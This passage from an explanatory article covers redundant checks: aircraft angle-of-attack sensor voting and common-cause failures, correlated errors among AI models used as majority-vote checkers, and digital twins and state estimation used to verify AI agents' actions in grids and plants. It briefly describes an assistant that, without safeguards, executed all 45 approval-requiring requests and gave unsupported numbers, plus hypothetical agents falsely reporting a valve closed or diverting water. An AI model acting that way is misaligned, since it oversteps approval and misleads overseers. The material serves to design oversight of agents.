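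If the computer can't resolve a disagreement between sensors, it has to switch off whatever depends on the reading or fall back to a simpler mode, and alert the pilots. Airbus aircraft normally fly in *normal law*, in which the computers provide protections such as keeping the pilots from stalling the aircraft. *Alternate law* removes some of these protections, and *direct law* removes all of them.

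### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each sensor has a probability *p* of failing on a given flight, independently of the others. Two or more of three sensors then fail with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For *p* = 0.001, the results per million flights are:

| Arrangement | Exactly one sensor wrong | Two or more sensors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 (the computer uses the wrong reading) | |
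| Two sensors, compared | 1,998 (the function switches off) | 1 (the error may go unnoticed) |
| Three sensors, with a vote | 2,994 (the function continues) | 3 (the wrong reading may win) |

Two sensors are slightly better than three at preventing an unnoticed error, but with only two, the aircraft loses the function that relies on them on about 2,000 flights per million. The third sensor mainly keeps that function available.

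A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that causes several supposedly separate sensors or checks to go wrong together. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of each sensor's failures are of this kind and affect all three sensors. These shared failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 per million flights, while independent failures contribute 2.7 per million. Three sensors are still about 19 times better than one, but the formula for independent failures gives a factor of more than 300.

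If better sensors of the same kind each fail a tenth as often, independent double failures become a hundred times rarer but shared failures only ten times rarer, so shared failures become more common relative to independent ones. With two more sensors, three of the five would have to fail independently, which happens about once in 100 million flights, but the 50 shared failures per million flights would remain. In the example with three sensors, shared failures outnumber independent double failures once they make up more than about 0.3 percent of all sensor failures.

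Failures with a shared cause are also harder to detect. A computer can detect a fault when two sensors disagree, as they often will if they fail for unrelated reasons, but sensors that freeze at the same moment give the same wrong reading.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. The 737 has a vane on each side of the nose that measures this angle, but MCAS "was designed to rely on a single AOA (Angle of Attack) sensor", according to the Indonesian investigators' report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The probability of a wrong reading reaching MCAS was therefore *p*, the probability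 that a single vane is wrong, even though the aircraft carried a second vane whose reading could have exposed the error.

The vane on the Lion Air flight was misaligned, according to the same investigation (Bellamy, 2019). The investigators made 89 findings and also criticized pilot training, fault reporting and the oversight of certification. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed right after takeoff, according to comments by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, in Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*.

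Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors before acting, according to a company statement quoted by World of Aviation. The comparison can't show which sensor is faulty, but that isn't necessary if MCAS can stay off while the pilots fly the aircraft.

### Two frozen sensors and a working third

The Airbus A320 has three vanes. On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The flight, XL Airways Germany 888T, was a check flight before the aircraft went back to its owner. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the vanes, according to *Hands across the sea* by the BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011). Water entered two of the sensors and froze during the cruise. They stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the BEA's findings, reproduced on the aviation website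 Code7700. Both angles were normal for cruising flight, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

The crew then began to check the protection that prevents a stall. The Airbus manual specifies an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this check, but they did it at about 3,000. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protection to engage, but it couldn't because it depended on the frozen vanes. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organization, the third sensor, which still worked, triggered it.

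The captain added full thrust and tried to lower the nose. As the aircraft rolled, its airspeed readings diverged. The flight controls treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and reverted to direct law, which disabled the automatic trim. The trim had already moved the tail's horizontal stabilizer to its full nose-up position, and nobody moved it back by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning. The BEA's statement of causes, reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, also cites the low altitude and a check program written for trained test crews.

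Why did a working sensor fail to activate the protection? The clearest description of the voting rule comes from a later incident on an A321, a longer aircraft of the same family. BFU (2015), an interim report from Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the flight computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject one that is too far away. As long as they have rejected neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2, they calculate with those two alone. If two vanes are stuck at angle *a* and the third correctly reads *x*, the average is (2*a* + *x*)/3, and the distances from it are

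$$\text{working vane: } \tfrac{2}{3}\,|x-a| \qquad\qquad \text{each stuck vane: } \tfrac{1}{3}\,|x-a|.$$

The working vane is always twice as far from the average, so it reaches the rejection threshold first. Under this rule, the third sensor on Flight 888T could not have activated the protection, whether or not the computers had formally rejected it. It could still trigger the stall warning, which didn't depend on the vote. Taking the middle value would not have helped, because it can never exceed 4.2 when two sensors are stuck at 3.8 and 4.2.

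On the A321 flight in November 2014, two vanes froze at about 4.5 degrees during a climb out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The protection engages at a smaller angle as the aircraft speeds up, and when that angle fell to 4.2 degrees, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The fault message was for that sensor, and switching off its air data unit had no effect.

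Technicians on the ground then looked at the three separate angles and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the aircraft went into alternate law and handled normally again, about 55 minutes after the trouble began. The individual readings contained enough information to find the fault, but the result of the vote did not.

### Ice in all the airspeed probes of Air France 447

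Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. It measured airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. All of its probes flew through the same ice crystals. The probes have heaters, but the Flight Safety Foundation explains that crystals can still collect inside when they enter faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them.

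The case summary *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* reports that the left airspeed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right display for up to 61. Because the probes did not all fail and recover together, their readings disagreed, and the computers detected the disagreement. They rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverted to a mode with fewer protections, as another Flight Safety Foundation article describes. This was the designed response, but it gave a startled crew manual control at high altitude with unreliable speed displays. The displays recovered within about a minute, but the crew still lost control, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

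The computers would have done worse if two probes had drifted together. The 2011 Airbus procedure *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC* warns that the computers would then reject the one correct source and use the two wrong ones.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the finding that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, had analyzed earlier cases of probe icing and "decided not to make the probe change mandatory". Airbus and Air France began modifying aircraft two days before the crash.

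Pilots can also misread an alert about disagreeing sensors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated an A320 flight on which the crew ignored a stall warning they took to be false. The warning was real, and the vanes that measure angle of attack were working properly. The bureau found that a brief disagreement between airspeed readings could lead crews to suspect the vanes instead.

### Sensors that fail for different reasons

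The remedy for common-cause failure is *diversity*, which means using measurements that the same event is unlikely to spoil together. Raab and Fezans write in *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (2024) that comparing duplicate sensors is not enough when they share a cause of failure or fail one after another. They recommend *analytical redundancy*, in which a computer estimates the quantity from other instruments and compares the estimate with the sensor's reading. Operators of power grids and factories do this with a model of the whole system.

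For angle of attack, a rough estimate needs no vane. In flight with the wings level and no vertical wind,

$$\text{angle of attack} \approx \text{pitch angle} - \text{flight path angle},$$

where the pitch angle is how far the nose points above the horizon and the flight path angle is how steeply the aircraft is climbing. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can supply both, and water on the fuselage doesn't affect them. When the stall warning first sounded on Flight 888T, the nose was 18.6 degrees up and the aircraft was sinking slightly, so its angle of attack was close to 20 degrees. The frozen vanes read about 4. A vane's reading needs correcting for the way the fuselage bends the airflow, but that can't explain a gap of this size.

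Flight 888T did have one check that used different evidence. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The two weights disagreed, and the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight) appeared on a cockpit screen. The crew didn't notice it, so nobody acted on the evidence, as happened with the uranium in THORP's sump samples.

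Estimates from other instruments are useful only if those instruments don't depend on the suspect sensor. On the 737, a faulty angle-of-attack vane can also corrupt airspeed and altitude data, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). An angle-of-attack estimate based on that airspeed could therefore repeat the vane's error.

Sensors also need separate maintenance, because a team that services all of them can repeat the same mistake on each. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0241* (2025) concerns incorrect drawings of the mounting plates for all three angle-of-attack sensors on A330s and A340s, which were available on an Airbus website from 2008 to 2024. Work done from these drawings could leave a sensor's errors undetected. Having different people service the sensors on different days would have reduced the risk at Perpignan, but not the risk from the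 drawings, because every mechanic could have used the same ones. An independent test after the work would address both problems.

All the sensors share the same voting software. After an incident on a Qantas A330 in 2008, investigators found that repeated spikes from one of three data units could push the nose down in a very specific situation. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes Airbus's redesign, which checks each reading for consistency and rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

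### Changes through 2026

US regulators required new flight-control software on the A320 family to better detect blocked vanes, including several blocked at once, according to the US Department of Transportation. They ordered another software upgrade in 2019 after reports of multiple blockages, according to a later notice from the department. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors* required the vanes themselves to be replaced after the A321 incident. The A330 had a similar problem, with every vane blocked during a climb. EASA suspected the conic plates fitted with the sensors as a cause, according to an order quoted in the forum thread *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?*

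Besides comparing the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack vanes, Boeing's new system uses five software monitors to check whether each vane's behavior is physically plausible. At takeoff, for example, a vane should briefly swing to a high angle as the nose rises, then settle near zero as the aircraft gains speed. A vane struck by a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose its heating current. When a monitor detects a fault, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and which side the faulty vane is on. Pilots also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, the stall alarm that vibrates the control column.

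Since each vane has to pass these tests separately, the monitors could in principle expose two vanes that fail together. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past vane failure. This is good evidence about known kinds of failure, but it comes from the manufacturer, which gives no false alarm rate. Its examples concern takeoff and bird strikes, so they don't show how the system would handle vanes that froze during cruise.

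US law requires these changes across the whole MAX fleet. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, Boeing must pay to add a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch to silence false alarms. The deadlines ran from the certification of the 737 MAX 10, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted on 20 October 2026. Newly certificated aircraft must have the changes from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), about eleven years after the first crash.

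### Several AI models as checks on one another

Many companies have several AI models check an answer and accept the majority's verdict. If three models are each independently wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 2.8 percent of cases. If all three share half of each model's errors, the majority is wrong about 5.7 percent of the time, which is not much better than one model. Independent errors matter more for models than for aircraft sensors because models err far more often, but shared errors still cause most of the majority's errors once they make up about a fifth of each model's errors. When the verdict is either "done" or "not done", any two mistaken models will also agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

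Recent tests suggest that models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because a question has only a few wrong options. The voting results are more telling:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
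|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 correct | 98.4% |

If the errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 70 percent of the time would reach about 95 percent accuracy by majority vote. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent of questions. Independent models would all be wrong that often only if each had an error rate of about 76 percent.

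An earlier comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found an extreme case in Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of questions, and on 99.87 percent of those they gave the same wrong answer. A user who checked the first model against the second would have caught almost none of these errors. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Both models are old, but the study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so newer models may be no more independent.

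A smaller test supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all answered 6 of 46 science questions wrongly. On the questions that models from both companies missed, they often chose the same wrong option with high confidence. One such comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

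These are exam questions, and errors in checking an agent's work may overlap more or less. They could easily overlap more, because the checkers usually read the same transcript, and a false statement in it can mislead all of them. Advani's five judges had this problem with confident closing messages. Using different models may not help if they all read the same transcript, just as using different brands of vane may not help if the same hose has soaked them all.

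Disagreement between models, like disagreement between two vanes, is still a useful warning that a person can investigate. Agreement is weak evidence unless at least one checker uses information from another source, such as a supplier's invoice.

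## Checking grids and industrial plants against a digital twin

An aircraft's computers can estimate the angle of attack from two other angles. A power grid or a chemical plant has thousands of related quantities, so making the same kind of comparison there requires a model of the whole system. A *digital twin* is a computer model of a particular physical system that people or software keep up to date with data from that system. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) adds that a twin must make predictions and inform decisions. Information must also flow both ways, with sensor data updating the model and the model's results changing what people or controllers do to the physical system. A simulation of a typical power station is not a twin, because nobody updates it with readings from one particular station.

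Before an agent acts, operators can simulate the action in a digital twin to see whether it would overload a power line or overheat a reactor. Afterwards, they can compare the twin's predictions with sensor readings. Only the second check measures what the agent did, so only that check could detect a valve that closed in the model but is stuck open in the plant.

### State estimation in power grids

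Grid operators have compared models with meters for decades, using a calculation called *state estimation*. The state is a set of numbers from which the model can calculate everything else. In a power grid, it consists of the size and timing of the voltage at each *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Meters measure some of the voltages and power flows, always with some error. The measurement model is

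$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown state values and $e$ is the list of measurement errors. The matrix $H$ converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. Many grid measurements do not depend on the state in this simple linear way, so the software solves a series of linear approximations.

The *weighted least-squares estimate* $\hat{x}$ is the state that makes the following sum as small as possible:

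$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big(z_i - (Hx)_i\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of meter $i$, so accurate meters count for more than poor ones. If $R$ is the matrix with the squared standard deviations on its diagonal, the solution is

$$\hat{x} = (H^T R^{-1} H)^{-1} H^T R^{-1} z.$$

The *residual* is the difference between a sensor reading and the value predicted by the model, or $r = z - H\hat{x}$. Some residual is expected, because meters have errors. If the model is right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, $J(\hat{x})$ follows a *chi-square distribution* with $m - n$ degrees of freedom. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes the usual test, which raises an alarm when $J(\hat{x})$ is above a limit taken from that distribution. At a 5 percent significance level, the test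 raises a false alarm in 5 percent of checks on healthy meters.

The system has $m - n$ spare measurements. If that number is zero, the model can fit any readings exactly, so all the residuals are zero and the test can never raise an alarm, however wrong the meters are.

### Three meters at a pipe junction

The same mathematics works for water. Suppose one pipe splits into two, and each of the three pipes has a flow meter with a standard deviation of 2 liters per minute. The outflow meters read 60 and 40, and the inflow meter reads 106. There are only two unknowns, the outflows, because the inflow must equal their sum:

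$$\begin{pmatrix} 60 \\ 40 \\ 106 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_A \\ x_B \end{pmatrix} + e$$

The inflow reading is 6 higher than the two outflow readings together. Since the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate spreads this imbalance evenly, giving outflows of 62 and 42 and an inflow of 104. Each reading is 2 liters, or one standard deviation, from its estimate, so $J = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. A shortcut gives the same result by dividing the squared imbalance by the sum of the three variances:

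$$J = \frac{(106 - 60 - 40)^2}{2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = \frac{36}{12} = 3.0$$

With one spare measurement, the 5 percent limit is 3.84, so there is no alarm. If the inflow meter read 110, the imbalance would be 10 and $J$ would be 100/12, or 8.3, well above the limit.

The limit corresponds to an imbalance of about 6.8 liters per minute. A meter that consistently reads 6 liters per minute too high would trigger an alarm in about 41 percent of checks, and the error would have to reach 12.5 liters per minute to trigger one 95 percent of the time. Lowering the limit involves the same trade-off as it does in a nuclear plant's material balance.

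The test can also check what an agent says it has done. Suppose the meters read 60, 40 and 101, which agree well ($J = 0.08$), and an agent logs that it has closed the valve on pipe B. If the claim is true, $x_B$ is zero and only $x_A$ is unknown. The best estimate of $x_A$ is then 80.5, and $J$ rises to about 610, far above the limit of 5.99 for two spare measurements. The valve is almost certainly open, unless the inflow meter and the meter on pipe B are both badly wrong by similar amounts.

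*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) notes that checks against a model assume bad readings will differ greatly from the model's estimates, so they miss false readings that are consistent with the model.

### Finding the faulty meter

When the inflow meter reads 110, the alarm shows that something is wrong but not what. The inflow meter may read 10 liters a minute too high, or one of the outflow meters may read 10 too low. It may also be that all three meters are right and 10 liters a minute are leaking out at the junction, in which case the model is wrong because it assumes there is no leak.

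To find a faulty meter, engineers divide each residual by the standard deviation it would have if every meter were working properly. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the formula for this *normalized residual*:

$$r_i^N = \frac{|r_i|}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}}}, \qquad \Omega = R - H(H^T R^{-1} H)^{-1} H^T$$

If the largest normalized residual is above a limit, often 3, engineers remove the corresponding reading and estimate the state again. They repeat this until no residual exceeds the limit. At the junction, all three normalized residuals are 2.9, so the method gives no reason to suspect one meter over another.

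A second inflow meter would help. Suppose it has the same accuracy as the others and reads 101:

| Meter | Reading | Estimate | Residual | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outflow A | 60 | 62.2 | −2.2 | 1.7 |
| Outflow B | 40 | 42.2 | −2.2 | 1.7 |
| Inflow, first meter | 110 | 104.4 | +5.6 | 3.6 |
| Inflow, second meter | 101 | 104.4 | −3.4 | 2.2 |

$J$ is now about 13, above the limit of 5.99, and the first inflow meter is the outlier, because the remaining readings differ by only 1 liter without it. The extra meter would not help if one of the outflow meters were faulty, because the model checks only the sum of the two outflows. To find out which outflow meter was wrong, the operator would need a second meter on one of the outflow pipes.

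### Simulators as a check on agents that work on grids

Most recent work with AI agents runs the simulation before the agent acts, partly because language models are bad at calculating power flows on their own. In *VeraGrid-Agent*, Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) gave several language models 150 multiple-choice questions about electricity distribution networks. Without tools, the models answered 42.7 to 49.3 percent correctly. When they could write input for a simulator, run it and read the output, they answered 97.3 to 100 percent correctly. The simulator ran correctly, and the few remaining errors came from misinterpretation during multi-step reasoning.

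*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design rule. The language model chooses which calculation to run, a trusted solver runs it, and a separate check compares the result with physical and operating limits before anyone sees it. If the result fails the check, the agent can retry a limited number of times before it must report the failure. In one test, an agent tried to repair simulated networks that broke those limits after losing a piece of equipment. It repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3 percent. The separate check was necessary because the other 22 cases remained unrepaired.

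In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent carries out a plan on an isolated copy of the network, and another reruns the analysis to see whether the plan solved the problem without causing new ones. *GridMind* (2025) checks that the solver reached a solution and that power supplied matches power used within a small tolerance. This tests the arithmetic well, but the results can pass even if the network model is missing a line.

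*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for control-room staff, built on a model of the Greek transmission grid. The grid model has 35 buses and 46 lines and uses real measurements from published grid and weather data. The assistant can request only nine approved tools, and some requests also need an operator's approval. The language model refers to numbers only by label, and software outside it inserts every number into the answer from the tools' results.

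In 590 runs, the assistant completed 93.7 percent of its tasks, and the researchers found no violation of these rules in the saved records. Without the protective software, the same language model carried out, without approval, all 45 requests that required it. The tools' results supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of its answers that contained any.

The assistant can report genuine numbers that don't answer the question. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, it chose the wrong data, date, hour or number of records. For example, it answered a question about wind power with the solar forecast. The answer shows the name and time of each value, so a careful operator could notice the mistake.

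The twin is also only a rough copy of the grid, even though it uses live data. To reconstruct a given hour, the software divides the measured national demand equally among the model's 20 loads, regardless of how much each area uses. It also divides each type of generation equally among the eligible generators. The totals match the measurements, but the calculated flow on a particular line may be far from the real one. To check whether an agent had relieved an overloaded line, an operator would need to add measurements from that part of the grid. Mylonas and colleagues present the system as a prototype. It controlled no grid equipment, and the requests that needed approval started simulations and forecasts.

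### Agents in industrial plants

A few researchers have let agents control physical equipment on a small scale. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had agents try to hold the average temperature of a laboratory kit with two heaters steady while disturbances affected the heaters unequally. The system first simulates each proposed change in a digital twin of the kit, and a validator checks the result against fixed limits. If the change fails, another agent explains the problem in a new prompt and the first agent tries again. The agents performed about as well as a PID controller, the standard kind of automatic feedback controller, but they sometimes ignored instructions or approximated the heating equations too coarsely.

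Later tests on larger processes took place entirely in simulation. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recover a four-tank mixing plant from faults such as a leak or a failing pump. The agents could act only after their plan had passed checks against a simulation and a set of fixed rules. If they found no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system took over. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. The results for the five faults add up to only 50 runs per model, with 50 successes for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 for GPT-4o-mini. The other ten runs may be the fault-free trials the researchers also ran, in which case GPT-4o-mini's success rate on faults was 82 percent.

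GPT-4o-mini did worst when a pump had degraded, succeeding in 5 of 10 runs. It switched on everything the plan required, but often switched on the main pump too. The researchers ran these tests on a Python simulation of the real mixing plant, which is in a university laboratory in Hamburg.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most detailed test of checking actions in advance. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed new purity targets for a simulated column. A program then copied the column's current state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checked the result against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the program rejected the proposal and used the last targets it had accepted.

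In 200 runs with this safeguard, the program checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. The blocks had very different effects:

| What happened after the block | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| The program replaced a harmful proposal with the column's specified target | 318 |
| The program replaced the specified target with the same target | 221 |
| The run ended, because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |

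Of the 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the specified purity of 99 percent was also the upper safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. The same overlap accounted for nearly all the runs that ended early. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit. A perfectly accurate simulator would still have blocked these proposals, because the fault was in the limits it had to enforce.

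The safeguard also missed a gradual failure. When the flow into the column rose by 20 percent, the agent sometimes treated the disturbed purity as its new target and lowered the target step by step. Each early step looked safe over the next 30 minutes, so the program accepted it. The program eventually blocked further steps, which at one operating point reduced the 95th percentile of the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. But the last accepted target had also drifted, so the column stayed away from its specification. Comparing each step with the original target as well as the safety limits would have revealed the drift earlier. Adding one instruction to the agent's prompt reduced the runs with this problem from 6 in 10 to none in 10.

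The twin behind all these blocks was nearly ideal, because the "plant" was itself a simulation whose state the program could copy exactly. The copy's only disadvantage was assuming that the incoming flow would not change. In a real column, the twin would have to estimate the state from sensors, and its equations would be approximate. Rosenthal's results show what advance checking can miss even with a very good model, but not how often an imperfect twin would approve a dangerous action.

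### Heating and cooling in buildings

Buildings would be a safer place to try this, since a bad setting usually makes people uncomfortable before it damages anything, but little testing has been done in real buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four had evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. Almost half of the studies were about building simulations.

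*ThermoLLM* (2026) describes a trial in a real office where a language model controlling the heating and cooling reduced energy use by 47.9 percent and discomfort by 26.3 percent compared with the baseline. *ThermoLLM*'s own controller ran on a building simulator. An energy meter can verify the office's energy savings without a twin, but the occupants have to report their own discomfort because a thermometer can't measure it.

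Many buildings would also be hard to model accurately. Neubauer and colleagues describe buildings that are decades old, poorly documented and repeatedly altered, with sensor names that vary by manufacturer. A twin built from the original drawings might include a duct that somebody removed years ago.

### How a twin loses its independence

A twin is an independent check only if its errors are unlikely to match the agent's, which becomes doubtful when agents build or maintain the twin. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes a design in which agents test their actions in the plant's twin and also add information to its knowledge base. If an agent records that a pipe can withstand 12 bar when it can withstand only 8, and the simulation uses that figure, the simulation will show a dangerous pressure as safe.

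*Self-Building Labs* (2026) has a similar weakness. One agent builds the twin from photographs and product documents, and another uses the twin to create the safety rules that every command must pass. An obstacle missing from the twin could therefore be missing from both the plan and the rules. The system does update the twin with status data from the physical devices, which helps with anything they can detect.

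An agent can still build a useful twin if the twin is checked against independent measurements. In *Recova* (2026), a coding agent builds a simulated copy of a robot's workstation. It adjusts the positions of objects and the way they touch until a replay of a recorded movement matches the real camera images. The images are good evidence because they don't come from the agent. But with enough adjustments, a model can match the recordings used to build it and still predict other movements badly. Someone other than the agent should test the twin on recordings the agent has never seen.

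A digital twin cannot check an agent's reports if they are its only source of data. At the pipe junction, the meter on pipe B could show that the agent had not closed the valve as it claimed. But if the twin takes the valve's position from the agent's log and receives no flow readings, it will show zero flow whether or not the valve is closed, so that match with the agent's claim is not evidence that the claim is true.

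The same problem can arise when the data come from real sensors. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a framework in which agents both learn about the plant and act on it through the twin. Xia lists the need for precise digital representations among the framework's limitations. If the twin shows a full tank as half empty, the agent may decide to add liquid, and a simulation that starts from the same wrong level will show room for it. A separate float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full would still work, because it does not depend on the twin.

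A twin that starts out accurate and independent can still drift from the plant as pumps wear out, pipes clog, and staff replace sensors. The National Academies warn that changes in the physical system, the data or the model can each affect a twin's validity, so a twin may need continual validation. Suppose a pump delivered 100 liters per minute when engineers calibrated the model, and wear reduces this by 1 liter per minute every month. After a year, the model still predicts 100, but the pump delivers 88. If the meter's standard deviation is 2, the residual of 12 is six standard deviations. An alarm would correctly indicate that the model no longer matches the plant, but it wouldn't show whether the agent did anything wrong. The twin may also approve actions that depend on flow the pump can no longer provide.

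One remedy is to recalibrate the twin every month but keep the original calibration for comparison. Monthly recalibration adjusts the model to the pump's declining flow, so the new loss each month is only 1 liter, half a standard deviation, which the test will rarely detect. But it would also hide a slowly growing leak or an agent that is gradually diverting water. By tracking how far the current calibration has moved from the original, the engineers would see that the pump appears to have lost 12 percent of its flow in a year, and could send someone to find out whether it is worn or the water is going somewhere else.

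## Driverless cars and the records kept by school buses, police and insurers

A driverless car carries far more sensors than a pump or a valve, but the company that runs the car usually keeps the recordings. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses gave the school district its own record of driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) is extended, and the cameras film those who don't.

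### Nineteen illegal passes

The first evidence was a phone video from Atlanta, which showed a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped school bus on 22 September 2025 while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and investigators thought similar incidents had probably happened before, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

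The Atlanta incident also prompted the Austin school district to review its own bus footage. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, as saying that bus drivers had reported nothing. By October the cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymo cars. On 29 October the district's lawyers asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated its software.

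On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote again. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. One car had driven past a bus just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

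The five later passes are limited evidence that the repair failed, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 19 passes took place on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended.

Waymo blamed a conflict between stopping for school buses and keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which its cars were also designed to do. A software release that most cars received in mid-September changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's own monitoring had found the first known case, from 22 September, so the company did not depend entirely on the district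 to learn of the fault.

The district's count did add pressure. On 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 incidents in an email asking Waymo whether it would pause service and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but Waymo owned them all and had already updated their software, so none had to be brought in. The company said the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

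### Violations after the repair

The bus cameras soon provided better evidence of whether the fix worked. They recorded Waymo cars passing buses on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo said every car had the new software by then. The district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December, according to its transportation director, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

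In January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own investigation. It later expanded the investigation to include a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

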